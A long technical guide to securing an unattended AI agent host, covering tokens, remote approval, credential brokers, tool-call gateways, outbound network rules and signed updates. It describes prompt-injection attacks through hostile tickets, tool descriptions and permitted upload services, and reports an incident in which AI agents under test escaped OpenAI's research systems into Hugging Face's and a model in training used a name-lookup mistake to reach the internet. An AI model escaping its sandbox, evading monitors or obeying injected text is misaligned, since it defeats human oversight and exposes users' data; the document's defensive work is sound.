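| Route | Who authenticates | Whom the token names | Usual lifetime | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client credentials | The agent | The agent | Minutes to an hour | The agent's access to one service |
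| JWT grant | The issuer of the statement, and ideally the agent | The agent | Minutes for the statement | A new access token, if the server doesn't authenticate the client |
| Token exchange | Ideally the agent, which also presents Dana's token | Dana, and the agent as actor | One minute and one hour in the standard's examples | The access that Dana lent |
| Transaction token | The service that received the request | The caller and one transaction | Very short | At most a repeat of that transaction |
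| Refresh token | Ideally the agent | Dana | Often weeks or months | New access tokens, if the server doesn't authenticate the client |

For long-running work, South prefers to give the agent a lasting identity separate from that of the person who started the task. This suits the ticket host, which would then need no refresh token. But South warns that such an identity is a valuable target, because an attacker who controls it can keep acting across several systems.

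### Approval from a distance

Sometimes an agent needs a permission that nobody granted in advance. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, lets it ask someone who is elsewhere:

1. The agent sends the authorisation server a request that names Dana, the permission it wants and a short explanation.
2. The server notifies an app on Dana's phone.
3. Dana authenticates on the phone and approves or refuses.
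4. If she approves, the agent receives an access token.

CIBA has three ways to deliver the answer. The agent can check for it periodically, the server can notify the agent that it's ready, or the server can send the token directly. Only periodic checking works for the ticket host, because the other two require the server to connect to the host, which accepts no incoming connections. The host also sleeps for more than an hour between runs, so a request made at the end of one run has to stay open until the next. The owner should therefore let requests last several hours.

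Under the IETF draft, an agent must not treat a click on "Allow" in its own interface as sufficient authorisation. It should turn the click into an approval by the authorisation server, for instance through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), before it accesses protected data. The agent's own software reports the click, so a compromised agent could report one that never happened. With CIBA, the user answers the authorisation server directly, and the agent can't forge the resulting token. According to the draft, CIBA fits poorly when an agent needs approval mid-task, because only the client can start the process.

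South objects to approving every action mainly because people can't keep up. In one of the paper's examples, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to where it gets the most clicks, and that one instruction leads to hundreds of operations within seconds. South therefore recommends that companies set limits in advance, such as a maximum budget, and ask a person only about unusual requests.

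The ticket host is slower, but the objection still applies. If each run makes 15 database lookups, that is 300 approvals a day, many of them at night. Pull requests are different because an engineer already has to review each change before it reaches the product, and that can happen in the morning. Remote approval is therefore best kept for rare events, such as a request to use a second repository, and the server should refuse the request if nobody answers.

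Even when approvals are rare, they can go wrong, because the agent writes the explanation that appears on Dana's phone. A malicious ticket could influence that text and make a dangerous request sound routine. The authorisation server should therefore also show the exact permission requested, in text that doesn't come from the agent.

### The ticket host's pull request

The agent needs no approval from Dana to open an ordinary pull request on its own authority. The process could go like this:

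1. The agent program starts a run and gets its one-hour certificate from SPIRE.
2. It connects to the company's authorisation server with mutual TLS and requests a token for opening pull requests in the repository `support-app`.
3. The server checks the certificate, looks up what the company allows this agent to do, and issues a token that lasts 10 minutes.
4. The agent sends the proposed change and the token to the code repository.
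5. The repository checks the token's signature, audience, expiry and scope, then opens the pull request under the agent's name.

A 10-minute token covers a 6-minute run with time to spare. If the agent gets one such token per run, the 20 tokens are valid for a total of 200 minutes a day, compared with 1,440 for the token in the original file. More importantly, a stolen token stops working within 10 minutes.

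Step 5 works only if the repository accepts tokens from the company's server, and many outside services don't. Red Hat calls this the "last mile" problem and gives GitHub, Slack and Amazon's storage service as examples, since each has its own kind of credential. On GitHub, the company could register an app for the agent. The app's private key can be used to get tokens that work for one hour and only in chosen repositories.

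GitHub's permissions are also broader than the company wants. To propose a change, the agent has to upload it to a new branch, a separate copy of the code, and the permission to do that also allows merging. The company therefore needs a repository rule that blocks any merge without a person's review.

If the app's private key were stored on the ticket host, an intruder could copy it and create new tokens from anywhere until someone replaced the key.

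### Credentials the agent can use but not read

A credential broker, such as the separate service in Claude Duet, can hold this key and add credentials to the agent's requests. South describes a similar gateway that accepts a modern agent token and swaps it for the simple key that an older service expects. For the ticket host, the agent would send its pull request to the broker with a placeholder where the repository's token belongs. The broker would check the agent's certificate and the request, then use the app's key to get a one-hour token. It would replace the placeholder with that token, forward the request and return only the result to the agent.

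An intruder on the ticket host would then find no repository key to copy but could still send requests through the broker, so the broker has to limit what those requests can do.

Each secret also needs a fixed destination. Otherwise, an attacker could use a malicious ticket to trick the agent into sending the placeholder to the attacker's server, and the broker would fill in the real token. The broker should also remove credentials from replies, because some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages.

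The broker should run on a different machine from the ticket host, because an intruder with administrator rights on that host could read the broker's memory. But a separate machine adds another point of failure. If it goes down at night, every run that needs the broker fails until someone repairs the machine.

### Checking each tool call with aiAuthZ

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) combines a broker with a gateway that checks every tool call before it runs. The gateway's rules are on a machine the agent has no credentials for, so a misled model can't change them.

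The gateway first identifies who sent each message. The user's software uses a secret key to compute a code for every message, covering the user's name, the session, the content, the time and a random number that works only once. By default, the gateway rejects messages whose timestamp falls outside a 300-second window. Each tool call must refer to the latest accepted message, and the gateway applies the permissions of the user who sent it. Text in a document, such as "the owner approves this", does not count as approval because it has no valid code.

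The gateway then checks whether the user's role may use the tool, whether details such as file paths and web addresses are acceptable, and whether the tool has reached its rate limit. It logs each decision with a hash of the previous log entry, so later edits are detectable.

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attacks adapted from a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead live agents. Each model faced each attack five times and failed if it made a dangerous tool call in any of the five runs. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused all eight attacks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused only three. The most expensive model, Opus 4.8, refused four.

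With the gateway, no dangerous call reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that this was bound to happen, because the test treated every caller as a stranger and the rules reserved the dangerous tools for owners. The result no longer depended on the model, which is the useful finding. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, too short to include a network trip to another machine.

A second test used banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, and was less flattering:

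| Measure | Fable 5 alone | Fable 5 with aiAuthZ | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with aiAuthZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Tasks completed during an attack | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |

The gateway blocked seven tool calls that the attacker wanted, but no attack succeeded without the gateway either. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, which explains the drop in completed tasks when there was no attack. These percentages are rough because each condition had only 20 pairs of task and attack.

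Kodathala also compared the design with simplified versions of two rivals on nine cases from the original study. aiAuthZ blocked all nine, a version that checked only the details of each call blocked four, and one that relied only on delegation tokens blocked none. The five cases that only aiAuthZ blocked involved impersonation, where a command is acceptable from the owner but not from a stranger. Kodathala rebuilt the rivals' rules instead of running their software, so the comparison shows what each component adds but can't establish which product is better.

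On the ticket host, the identity check would add little. No person sends a message to start a run, so a scheduler on another machine would have to sign one under a system account. Every tool call in that run would then have the same identity, whether the agent was following its instructions or a hostile ticket. Kodathala states that when an injection acts under the current user's authority, only the rules on details and rates can stop it.

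The gateway also can't check calls that bypass it. In trials with two agent programs whose built-in tools were still switched on, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway, so the ticket host's owner would have to disable them. Like AEGIS, the gateway can also miss harm done through a series of permitted actions.

### When nobody can list the agent's actions in advance

All these rules require someone to decide what the agent may do, yet people use agents partly because they can handle situations nobody planned for. An agent with a short list of permitted actions fails at useful work, but a list long enough to cover every possibility is no longer least privilege. The IETF draft doesn't resolve this conflict, because it relies on a planning step to translate the agent's task into specific permissions and leaves the method out of scope.

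Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, accept that nobody can write a complete list in advance. They argue that nobody needs to, as long as the system refuses unknown actions and records them. Suppose the ticket host's agent tries to read a build log to find out why a test failed:

1. The agent attempts an action called "read build log", which the company has never defined.
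2. The control system refuses it.
3. An administrator sees the attempt in a list the next morning.
4. The administrator defines the action and allows it for `support-app` only.
5. The agent can read that repository's build logs from its next run.

The list therefore grows with experience, and an omission causes a delay instead of a leak. A person who is refused usually stops, but an agent may retry hundreds of times, so Oswal and Cadeddu's system records refusals in one row per type of action instead of one per attempt. It stores the names of the fields in the request but not their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are sensitive. The system still refuses the action if it fails to record the refusal.

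This answers the objection well if a delay is acceptable. On an unattended host, a new kind of task fails until an administrator can review it. A support ticket can usually wait until morning, but a response to a power failure might not.

The process also depends on the administrator's judgement, because a hostile ticket could make the agent repeatedly try to export the customer table, and the entry might look like a genuine need. Tools have to be narrow too. If the agent has a general tool for running commands, the system would treat almost everything the agent does with it as the same known action, "run a command", and would not refuse it.

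Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which is developing such a system. It runs only in a few private pilots, and they report no measured results. They acknowledge that every action waits for a decision, each agent needs an extra program beside it to manage its credentials, and an outage of the control system stops every agent it governs. They also say that simpler checks inside the agent's own program are enough if the possible actions are few and fixed, everything runs within one trusted organisation, and no outsider will need proof of what happened.

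The ticket host meets the first of these conditions because its agent has only a few types of action. The company can't predict the details, such as which customer the agent will look up, but it can limit them in the database service. The service could accept only a ticket number from the current run, instead of any query, and find the right customer itself. If one of five tickets in a run is hostile, the agent could at worst expose the other four customers' records rather than the whole table.

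South suggests also limiting each credential to a fixed number of operations, since cancelling it might take too long. With a cap of 15 lookups per run, a redirected agent would soon reach the limit. The database service can enforce both limits even if an attacker takes over the agent program, which would defeat any checks inside that program.

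## How far can network rules limit what the agent reaches?

Network rules, like the limits in the database service, can hold even if an attacker takes over the agent program. An inbound rule limits which sources may connect to the host. An outbound rule restricts which destinations the host, or one program on it, may connect to. A firewall applies both regardless of the model's output, so text in a ticket can't turn them off.

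### Why the host should accept no incoming connections

A program that listens for connections from the internet has to process data from strangers before authenticating them, so a flaw in its login code can let an attacker in without a password. The ticket host avoids this because it starts every connection itself. Its firewall tracks the connections the host opens, lets the replies in and drops all other incoming traffic.

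Many support systems can notify a customer's server as soon as a ticket arrives, but that server needs an open port. The ticket host instead checks for new tickets at the start of each run, so a ticket waits up to 72 minutes.

OpenClaw's gateway includes a control panel, a web page from which the owner runs the agent. Anyone who gets into it gains the agent's access to mail, files and accounts. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, reported that a researcher had found hundreds of these panels on the public internet by 25 January.

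Companies that scan the internet were soon counting tens of thousands of OpenClaw instances. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes a search for the title of the panel's web page. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* describes how the security company Bitsight probed OpenClaw's default port, 18789, across the whole internet every day and totaled the distinct instances. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 instances in the first 24 hours of scanning. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) and Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) each give a later count that also uses Censys data.

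| Source | Date in 2026 | What the scan counted | Exposed instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Pages with the panel's title | 21,639 |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Distinct instances on the default port over the whole period | More than 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | Instances found in the first 24 hours | More than 40,000 |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | Software fingerprints on four ports | 63,070 |
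| Help Net Security | 7 April | Exposed control panels | 85,478 |

These counts are hard to compare, partly because one address can host several instances. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses. CyberDesserts compared the 31 March count with SecurityScorecard's February peak of 135,000 and concluded that exposure had halved. But the counts based on Censys data rose between January and April, so the apparent fall may only reflect the two companies' different methods. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, cites checks in late March that found about 500,000 instances, roughly eight times the Censys figure from the same period. The safest conclusion is that at least tens of thousands of instances were open to the internet that spring.

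Censys found that most exposed panels still required a token, so an exposed panel has not necessarily been hijacked. But Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token, and SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of the instances it observed as vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine. According to CyberDesserts, 9,993 addresses were scanning port 18789 on 31 March, and the monitoring company GreyNoise classified 3,282 of them as malicious, although other software also uses that port.

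Cruz attributes the exposure mostly to owners wanting to reach their agent from anywhere. Some turned off OpenClaw's check on the visitor's device. Others put a reverse proxy, a program that accepts web requests and forwards them, on the same machine. OpenClaw then treated every visitor as a local user, which could leave the panel open without a login.

The project has since closed several of these gaps. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway now won't start on an outside address without authentication. It also rejects blank tokens, published example tokens, and logins that arrive through a local proxy the owner hasn't configured. The project's audit tool warns about any token under 24 characters.

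On an ordinary installation, the gateway listens only on the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. Censys described the same default in January, although SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenClaw listened on all network interfaces "out of the box". Inside containers, the gateway still listens on all interfaces because it has to accept traffic from outside the container. With Docker, traffic to a published container port can also bypass the host's usual firewall rules, so the owner has to add the restriction to Docker's own rules.

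Owners who need remote access to the panel can keep it on the loopback address and reach it through SSH port forwarding or Tailscale, according to OpenClaw's *Remote access (SSH, tunnels, and tailnets)*. The ticket host needs neither, because it fetches its settings from the management server.

Closing the port doesn't stop every attack. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that the January flaw that let a malicious website steal OpenClaw tokens also worked against loopback-only installations, because the owner's browser made the connection. A hostile ticket can also reach the agent without an open port, because the agent fetches it over a connection the host opened. Once the agent has read the ticket, only the outbound rules limit where the agent can send data.

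### Outbound rules, from addresses to callers

By default, most machines can connect to any destination. A stricter owner sets the firewall to refuse every connection that isn't on a list. How well this works depends on which details of a connection the firewall can check against the list.

The simplest rules use numeric addresses. Every packet carries its destination's address and port, which the firewall can read even when the contents are encrypted. Such rules work well for the company's own database, whose address the company controls, but badly for large outside services, which change their addresses often and share them with others. A content delivery network, which serves websites on behalf of their owners, may run thousands of sites from one address, so a rule that lets the agent reach the code repository could also let it reach an attacker's site.

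Rules based on domain names keep up with changing addresses:

1. The agent program looks up the address of `api.model.example`.
2. The firewall's lookup service checks that name against the list and returns the address.
3. The firewall permits connections to that address for a limited time.
4. The program connects.

The last check is still on the address, so another site at the same address can get through. Some firewalls also read the name a program sends at the start of an encrypted connection. But a program can give a permitted name there and request a different site once the encryption starts, unless the service refuses the mismatch. A newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name from the firewall.

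An inspecting proxy can check much more because it decrypts the traffic. The company installs its own certificate authority on the host, so that the host trusts certificates the proxy creates. The agent then has an encrypted connection to the proxy, and the proxy has another to the outside service. The proxy can read each request's method (whether it fetches or changes something) and path (what it concerns). It can permit `GET /tickets/4127` and refuse `DELETE /tickets/4127`, which a name-based rule would treat the same.

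That precision has drawbacks. The proxy handles every secret and customer record in readable form, so it is a valuable target. It breaks connections from programs that accept only the service's original certificate and connections to services that expect the agent's own certificate. Some services use one path for every operation and specify the operation in the request body, so the proxy has to parse the body too.

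Even an inspecting proxy may be unable to identify which program on the host sent a request. The host's kernel can, and its firewall can apply different rules to different user accounts. According to flyingpenguin's *Build an OpenClaw Free (Secure), Always-On Local AI Agent*, NVIDIA's NemoClaw, a security layer for OpenClaw, shows the owner the destination, port and program file behind each blocked connection, and the owner can then approve it for the session or permanently. On an unattended host, nobody would see the approval request, so the connection has to stay blocked. As with SPIRE's process checks, the program file is also weak evidence of which script opened the connection when many scripts share one interpreter.

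The flyingpenguin article argues for checking each tool call instead of relying on network rules, and for running approved commands in a container with no network. Its author is building a product that works this way, so the comparison isn't neutral. The two methods can also be combined, so that the check can stop a command before it runs and a network rule still applies if an approved command does something the check didn't anticipate.

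The table shows how each kind of rule handles three attempts to get around a list of permitted destinations.

| Rule | Site that shares an address with a permitted service | Attacker's account on a permitted service | Hostile command that contacts a permitted destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Domain name | Often misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Inspecting proxy | Blocks it | Blocks it if the path names the account | Misses it unless the command lacks a credential |
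| Address and calling program | Misses it | Misses it | Blocks it if the command runs as another user |

All four block a connection to an unknown server at its own address, but none stops the genuine agent from putting customer records in a permitted pull request.

### The ticket host's outbound rules

If outside companies run the support system, the code repository and the model provider, the agent can reach them through the credential broker from the previous section. The broker already reads the agent's requests in order to add credentials, so it can also serve as the inspecting proxy. The agent then needs no direct route to the internet, although the company's gateway could allow direct connections to each service.

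| Program on the host | Destination | What it may do there |
|---|---|---|
| System services | Time, certificate, management and update servers | Only what the host may do before the agent starts |
| SPIRE daemon | SPIRE server | Renew the programs' credentials |
| Agent program | Vault | Fetch the secrets for this run |
| Agent program | Authorisation server | Get access tokens |
| Agent program | Database service | Look up the customer behind a ticket in this run |
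| Agent program | Broker | Send requests to the three outside services |
| Commands and test machine | None | Nothing |

That leaves nine destinations, all inside the company's network, and the agent program can use four of them. The broker has its own short list:

| Outside service | What the broker forwards |
|---|---|
| Support system | Requests to read tickets |
| Code repository | Requests to read files, create branches and open pull requests in `support-app` |
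| Model provider | Requests for the model's next step |

The broker can be more precise than GitHub's own permissions because requests to merge a change go to a different path from requests to upload one, and the broker refuses the requests to merge. The repository's rule against unreviewed merges is a second barrier.

The broker needs its own outbound rules because it can reach the internet. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) warns that an agent that takes over a permitted service can reach whatever that service can. If the broker could contact any website, an agent that exploited a flaw in it could too. With the list above, such an agent would gain access to three outside services. It would also gain every credential the broker holds, so the broker shouldn't serve other agents with wider access.

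The company should enforce the host's network rules in more than one place. The host's firewall can distinguish the agent's user account from the one that runs commands, but an intruder with administrator rights can delete the firewall's rules. The company's gateway is out of that intruder's reach, and it accepts only programs with the right certificate. Because the gateway can't check traffic that never enters the tunnel, the branch office's router should drop everything from the ticket host except the tunnel and connections to the office's own Tang servers, which unlock the host's disk.

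The ticket host may reach only nine destinations, while an ordinary laptop contacts hundreds of addresses a day, so any attempt by the host to reach a tenth suggests a fault or an attack and should raise an alert. However, routine changes can also cause failures. If the support system moves to a new domain at midnight, every run fails until an administrator updates the broker.

### Cloud metadata addresses

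If the company moved the ticket host to a rented virtual machine, the address of the cloud provider's metadata service, usually 169.254.169.254, would also matter. Programs on the machine can contact this service to get the machine's settings, the signed identity statement, and temporary credentials for any cloud permissions the owner has attached to the machine. The service requires no password because being on the machine counts as sufficient proof.

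The agent's commands also run on the machine, so if the owner has given the machine access to the company's backups, any script in the repository's tests could request credentials and read those backups. Depending on the provider, the credentials may also work from other computers until they expire, often several hours later.

The usual network controls don't cover this address. The cloud provider's equipment answers the request before it reaches the company's gateway or proxy. A program can use the numeric address directly, so there is no name lookup to block. Some firewalls are also configured to allow all "local" addresses, which can include this one.

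The block therefore has to be on the machine itself and set separately for each user account, so that a system service that needs the identity statement can keep its access while the agent and its commands get none. The owner should also attach as few cloud permissions to the machine as possible. Some providers offer a stricter mode in which a program must first request a session token and replies can't travel beyond the machine into a container. This mode helps against requests relayed through another program, but a command running directly on the machine can request the token too.

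The broker needs the same protection if it runs in the cloud. It makes the agent's requests from its own machine, so it must refuse to forward any request to a metadata address. Otherwise the agent could receive the broker's credentials.

### Permitted services that carry data out

A list of permitted destinations controls where data goes but does little to control who receives it there. Most large services host many customers at the same address and domain name. If such a service accepts uploads, an attacker can open an account there and receive data through a permitted connection.

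In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that hidden instructions in a document could lead Anthropic's Claude to upload a user's data to an attacker's Anthropic account. The environment in which Claude ran code could contact only a short list of services, but the list included Anthropic's developer API, so the network rule allowed the upload.

The remedy is to restrict requests to the owner's account at each destination. On the ticket host, the broker removes any credential the agent puts in a request and adds the company's own. If the agent uses an attacker's model provider key from a hostile ticket, the broker discards the key and the text goes to the company's account. For the repository, the broker also checks that the path names the company's `support-app`. Some cloud providers offer a similar control. Google's can limit where data flows even when a program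 has valid credentials, according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026).

However, other people may be able to read the company's own account. Everyone with access to `support-app` can read the agent's pull requests, and if the repository is public, anyone can. Limiting the size of each change would help only a little. A limit of 200 lines of 80 characters, which leaves room for a useful fix, also allows 16,000 characters of data, enough for 160 customer records of 100 characters each. The database service's own limits are more effective because they restrict what the agent can look up.

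The model provider also receives whatever the agent reads. Podala Narasimha lists this as a remaining risk because the agent can't work without sending text to the model. The company can only reduce what the agent sees and rely on its contract with the provider. For example, the database service could leave out names and addresses when the agent needs only a software version and an error code.

### A framework for agents on Kubernetes

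Podala Narasimha's October 2026 paper applies many of these rules to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across a group of machines. The agents it covers maintain a company's software, for instance by reading logs and restarting failed programs. The design assumes that a successful prompt injection gives the attacker full control of the agent's tool choices, so no protection can depend on the model's behavior.

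The network layer is one of seven technical layers. It starts by refusing all incoming and outgoing connections for the agents and for the sandboxes in which they run code. It then lets the agent reach three things:

- the cluster's name-lookup service
- a gateway that checks each tool call
- a short list of outside domain names, typically just the model provider's

The agent has no route to the Kubernetes control interface. Separate tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials and make the changes. Sandboxes usually get no outside access. If a task needs the internet, the traffic goes through an inspecting proxy and a person has to approve it.

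The paper requires network rules for outside services to use domain names instead of IP addresses, because the addresses change. Support for such rules varies among the three largest cloud providers. Microsoft and Google offer them in their own Kubernetes services, but Amazon's built-in network rules don't support domain names, so its customers need extra software or a proxy. Google's version handles at most 50 addresses per name. Microsoft's costs extra and may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests per second for each pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs. A host like the ticket host would never approach these limits.

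The example policy lets the agent look up any domain name, although the agent can connect to only one outside service. Data hidden in those lookups could leave the cluster unless the lookup service has its own restrictions. The ticket host doesn't have this problem because the broker looks up the domain names of outside services.

Podala Narasimha evaluated the framework by reasoning alone, using a table of ten threats and four imagined attacks. The table shows which layers address each threat. For data theft, the main defences are the network rules and keeping secrets away from the agent. In one of the attacks, an outside tool that the company approved months earlier changes its description and instructs the agent to send it a secret. The gateway detects the changed description, the agent has no access to secrets, and the network rules stop the tool's server from contacting an arbitrary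 outside host.

The paper reports no attack success rates, delays or costs. It proposes four sets of experiments and leaves them for later work:

| Proposed experiment | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection tests in a realistic cluster | How often attacks succeed and normal tasks still work, with different layers switched on |
| Bypass tests | Whether each lower layer stops an attack when the layers above it are off |
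| Performance tests | How much delay the gateway and sandboxes add |
| Approval counts | How many requests people must answer, and how fast they do |

The bypass tests matter most because the argument for using several layers assumes that they fail independently. If one administrator writes the gateway's policy and the network rules from the same mistaken list, both may let the same attack through. Until somebody runs those tests, the framework is a sensible checklist whose protection has not been measured. According to the paper, refusing connections by default also breaks useful tools, such as those that fetch documentation.

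### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of its research systems and into Hugging Face's production systems. No human directed them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*.

OpenAI concluded that sandboxing alone can't contain highly capable models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's November safety statement. It redesigned its network so that one compromised program can't by itself open a route to the internet or to internal systems, SecurityWeek reported. It also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access, using a stored copy of the web instead, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

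Even OpenAI has had difficulty cutting a model off from the internet. On 20 September, a model in training used a mistake in the name-lookup settings to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused its frontier training until 1 October. The company then had its own agents look for weaknesses. The agents found ways to escape from virtual machines, but no easily exploitable route to the internet that they could also hide from OpenAI's monitors, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

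These measures cover OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that customers use released models in different settings, whereas models in development may not have finished their safety training. The decision to train offline is therefore not a recommendation to run every customer's agent offline. The ticket host's agent couldn't work offline because it has to read tickets and contact the model provider.

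The virtual machine that runs the repository's tests is a closer match because it executes code the company doesn't trust. It has no network access, so the libraries it needs must already be on the host. The company's gateway and router should still enforce the outbound rules in case a test escapes the virtual machine.

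## How are updates to the host and the agent protected?

The ticket host gets its test libraries, and everything else it installs, from the company's update server. The outbound rules have to allow that connection, so they can't block a harmful update that comes through it. The host therefore has to check each update itself before installing it.

### What can change on the ticket host

An attacker could change the agent's behaviour through any of eight components.

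| Component | Who usually changes it | Signature the host can check | Existing check that would notice a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The server's maker | Nearly always | Boot measurements |
| Operating system | The Linux distribution | Nearly always | Boot measurements, for the bootloader and kernel |
| Agent program | Its developer | Often | SPIRE's hash of the program file |
| Libraries | Many outside developers | Sometimes | None |
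| Skills | Strangers, through a public registry | Rarely | None |
| Tool servers | Whoever runs them | Rarely | A gateway that compares tool descriptions |
| Instructions | The company's own staff | Rarely | None |
| Remote model | The model provider | Never, because the host receives only the model's output | None |

Ordinary servers have the first four components too. The other four are specific to agents and are the least protected. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a new tool description can change what an agent does without altering any code or version number, and that conventional tools for checking software's origin don't check these descriptions. The same is true of instructions. If someone changed an instruction on the ticket host from forbidding customer data in pull requests to requiring it, the boot measurements, the program's hash and the agent's certificate would all stay valid.

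A check can also become outdated. A company usually checks a component once, at installation, and relies on that result for every later request, but a library may since have updated itself or the provider may have switched to another model.

### Why encryption and one signature are not enough

An encrypted connection proves which server the host has reached and stops others from altering files on the way. It doesn't protect the host if an attacker controls the server, because a harmful file then arrives over a valid connection.

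Signing the update file helps if the signing key is kept somewhere other than the update server. But a file's signature stays valid even after someone finds a flaw in the file. Suppose version 40 of the agent program fixes a serious flaw in version 39. An attacker who controls the update server could offer version 39 again with its genuine signature, or keep telling the host that version 39 is the latest. If the developer uses one key for all signing, anyone who steals it can also sign files of their own.

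Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software. Their work led to The Update Framework (TUF), a specification begun in 2009 that divides trust among several keys and gives every signed statement an expiry date. The operating system Fuchsia uses a version of TUF, according to Fuchsia's *Software Update System*.

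### How TUF checks an update

TUF works alongside the program that installs updates. It provides small signed files, called metadata, which that program uses to check which files to trust. Four roles sign the metadata, each with its own keys. The lifetimes below are examples for the ticket host.

| Role | What its file states | Where its keys are | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys count for each role, and how many must sign | Offline, with several people | 1 year |
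| Targets | The hash and size of each file the host may install | Offline, with the release engineers | 90 days |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | Offline | 30 days |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the current snapshot file | Online, on the update server | 24 hours |

The timestamp key has to be online because an automatic process signs a fresh timestamp file every hour or so. TUF can't provide the host's first trusted copy of the root file, so an engineer installs it during set-up.

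Suppose the company has just published version 42 of the agent program. That night, the ticket host's updater does the following:

1. It notes the time and uses it for every expiry check, so a file can't expire halfway through the update.
2. It looks for a newer root file. If it has version 3, it requests version 4 and accepts it only if enough of the keys in version 3 and enough of the keys in version 4 signed it. It repeats this until there is no newer version, then checks that the last one hasn't expired.
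3. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the version number and the expiry date. If the version number hasn't changed, there is nothing new and the updater stops.
4. It downloads the snapshot file and compares its hash with the one in the timestamp file. It also checks that no targets file has disappeared or gone back to a lower version number.
5. It downloads the targets file, checks that its version matches the snapshot file, and verifies the signatures and expiry date.
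6. It downloads the program, stopping if the file is larger than the listed size, and compares its hash with the one in the targets file. Only then may it install the program.

If any check fails, the updater abandons the update, reports the reason and tries again the next night. Each check blocks a particular attack:

| Attack | Example on the ticket host | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Forged file | The attacker replaces version 42 with their own program | The hash in the signed targets file |
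| Old version | The attacker offers version 39, which has a known flaw | Version numbers that may never go down |
| Frozen version | The attacker repeats yesterday's answers so that version 42 never appears | The timestamp file's 24-hour lifetime |
| Mixed versions | The attacker combines new instructions with an old agent program | The snapshot file's list of versions that belong together |
| Endless file | The attacker sends data until the disk is full | The size limits |

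Someone who steals the online timestamp key still can't get a forged program accepted. They could keep signing fresh timestamps for an old snapshot, but only until the snapshot file expires, after 30 days at most. This is why the other keys are kept off the update server.

An attacker who controls the connection can always block updates. TUF requires the updater to detect this but leaves the response to the owner. The ticket host could keep working after one night of failed updates, alert an administrator in the morning and pause the agent after a week. The expiry checks rely on the host's clock. An attacker who set the clock back a month could make old metadata look current, so the time server needs protection too.

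### One stolen key

Suppose three release engineers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each have a targets key on a separate hardware device, and the root file requires two of the three signatures. A thief steals Ana's device and its PIN, takes over the update server and publishes a harmful version 43.

The thief can sign a new targets file with Ana's key, but the ticket host will only look at it if the thief has also stolen the snapshot and timestamp keys. Even then, the host finds only one valid signature and needs two. Listing Ana's signature twice doesn't help, because the updater counts each key only once. The updater discards the file, keeps version 42 and reports the failure.

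The company then replaces Ana's key:

1. The holders of the root keys sign a new root file that lists Ben's key, Chloe's key and a new one for Ana. It also replaces the stolen snapshot and timestamp keys.
2. They publish it under the next version number.
3. The ticket host fetches it the following night and stops counting signatures from Ana's old key.

Nobody has to visit the host to update its keys. Even a machine that has been in storage for a year can catch up by downloading each root file it missed, in order. A new root file can also introduce keys for a post-quantum algorithm when the old keys need replacing.

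The benefit of a second signature is easy to estimate. If each key has a 1% chance of theft in a year, a system that relies on one key has a 1% chance of failing. With two of three, the chance that at least two keys are stolen is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. The company can also still publish updates if one engineer loses a device, which it couldn't do if it required all three signatures. But the calculation assumes that the thefts are independent. If all three keys are on the same build server, one break-in exposes them all and the threshold adds almost nothing.

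The root keys need the most care. If attackers steal enough of them, the company can't repair trust through the update channel, and The Update Framework advises assuming that the attackers have already installed malware on the affected machines.

### Build provenance and public signing logs

Ana and Ben can both sign a harmful program without knowing it, because they sign a finished file and an attacker may have changed it while the build server was producing it from the source code. Build provenance addresses this gap. It is a signed statement of which source code, build process and build service produced a file.

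SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, sorts build provenance into levels. Level 1 requires provenance but allows it to be unsigned. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs the provenance. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from influencing each other and to keep the signing key away from the commands the project runs during a build.

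Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need for a long-lived signing key:

1. The release process creates a new key pair and identifies itself to Sigstore with a short-lived token from the build service.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that names the release process and lasts about 10 minutes.
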